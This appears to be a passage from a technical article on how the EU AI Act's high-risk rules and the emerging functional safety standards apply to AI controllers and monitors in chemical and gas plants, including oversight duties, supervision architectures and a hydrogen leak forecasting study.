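The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts the refining and treatment of natural gas as gas supply, but leaves out oil. AI in this category qualifies as high-risk only if the government has formally identified its operator as critical and the AI itself protects people or property from physical harm. AI that only improves efficiency doesn't qualify. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) likewise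 excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as optimisation or automation.

| AI system at a plant in the EU | High-risk as critical infrastructure? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controller that saves steam on the acetone column | No | Chemical production is not on the list |
| AI that stops the same column when it detects danger | No | Same reason, though product rules may apply |
| Controller that saves steam in natural gas treatment | Probably not | Optimisation is not a safety function |
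| AI that stops the gas treatment unit when it detects danger | Yes, if the operator is a designated critical entity | It directly prevents physical harm |
| The same AI at an oil refinery | No | The gas category excludes oil |

Adding an operator approval step doesn't by itself change the classification. Several agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a supplier can't avoid the duties by splitting the software into parts.

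The treatment of maintenance software is less clear. The draft counts AI as a safety component if it detects a need for maintenance whose neglect could directly lead to harm, but it excludes a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines because independent safety systems remain in operation. By that reasoning, an AI monitor at a plant with a good SIS may fall outside the high-risk category. This makes sense only if the SIS can cope with the number of demands the AI creates. The draft isn't binding, and according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

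The second route is product safety law. AI is high-risk if it is a product on the Act's list, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent conformity assessment. The list includes pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in chemical plants. An AI built into a pressure vessel's protective device could therefore be high-risk, even at a plant that makes acetone. The Commission may reduce duplicate duties where the product's own law already gives equal protection.

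The Omnibus postponed the duties for both routes, to December 2, 2027 for the critical infrastructure category and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was the lack of harmonised standards, which give suppliers a recognised way to show compliance. An October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

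### What the high-risk duties require

High-risk AI must record events automatically throughout its life. The supplier and the plant must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if that suits the system's purpose. Six months is too short for slow faults. In the earlier example, the condenser took 40 weeks to foul, so a plant that deleted its logs after 26 weeks would have no record of the clean condenser by the time the valve reached its limit.

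The Act also requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. The Act sets no minimum for the time they must have to intervene. An operator of the column could have a working stop button but too little time to use it when the condenser fails, so the plant also needs the takeover calculation.

After selling the system, the supplier must collect and analyse data on how it performs. Serious incidents must generally be reported to the authorities within 15 days, or within two if they seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. The organisation running the plant must also monitor the system, and if it finds a risk to health or safety, it must suspend the system's use and inform the supplier.

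Retraining can shift these duties to the plant. A plant that substantially modifies a supplier's high-risk system takes on the supplier's obligations, including the conformity assessment. Changes that the supplier planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial, so a plant should check whether that assessment covers the retraining before it retrains such a model itself.

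### Technical documents on supervising an AI

Engineers will find little further guidance in the safety standards that is finished. TR 5469, the 2024 report that warns about continued learning, says that mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it. The report provides information but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, which is the arrangement on the column.

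*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) explains how the report classifies AI by its use. Level A1 covers AI that makes automatic decisions within a safety system. Level D covers AI that is separate from the safety function and cannot affect it. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes, by whether engineers can develop and review it fully, partly or not at all with existing methods.

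The report describes three designs for supervising an AI component, which plants can combine. A conventional backup can take over when a detector finds unsafe conditions, as in the Simplex architecture. A supervisor, such as a safety filter, can restrict the AI to safe actions. A voter can also compare the outputs of several models, though this helps less if the models share the same training errors.

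Flehmig and colleagues applied all three ideas to the refuelling of ships with hydrogen. Their AI estimates the size of a leak and forecasts how the gas will spread, so operators can act before an emergency shutdown. One program checks the incoming data, another monitors the AI, and the operators can override its output. A conventional shutdown system acts independently. On data from experiments in an open-ended channel, not a ship, the forecasts of hydrogen concentration were off by about 0.018 on average. The sensor precision was 0.01.

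They classify this AI as level D, which is reasonable for a tool that only informs operators, although their design lets it use the same sensors as the shutdown system, so one false reading could mislead both. Level D would be harder to defend for the column's controller. Raising the pressure setpoint makes the trip act more often, even though the controller doesn't alter the trip itself, and engineers should count that as an effect on the safety function.

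The planned successor is a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it, according to BSI, the British standards body. Part 1 will set requirements on the subject for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, the German standards body. Its scope again includes conventional safety functions that guard an AI. Part 3, a collection of examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026. Flehmig and colleagues described the specification as under development that October.

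### The gaps that remain

The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which its supplier defines, but an AI can create danger without having a safety purpose. In the earlier calculation, an optimiser that moved the column from 1.00 to 1.10 bar raised the accident rate about tenfold. The Act would not classify that optimiser as high-risk, although it could classify an AI that only watched for danger in a gas plant as high-risk. The process safety rules cover the optimiser only in general terms. Regulators could close much of this gap by asking plants to show how the AI changes the number of demands on each trip.

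No finished standard specifies how much testing a learned controller needs before it may run a hazardous unit, or how much of that testing to repeat after retraining. The 28 days in advisory mode and the 35-day trial in the example are judgements, and another careful engineer might choose different periods. TS 22440 may help, but no single number is likely to suit every process. A rule based on how many upsets the controller has faced would be more useful than one based on days.

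Incident reporting is also incomplete. A learned controller on a chemical column could cause ten needless trips without triggering the AI Act's reporting duty, and its owner would not have to tell other plants that run the same model. Oil and gas companies already pool failure data for valves and transmitters. Without any change in the law, chemical companies could do the same for AI controllers by sharing model versions, operating hours, upsets and trips.
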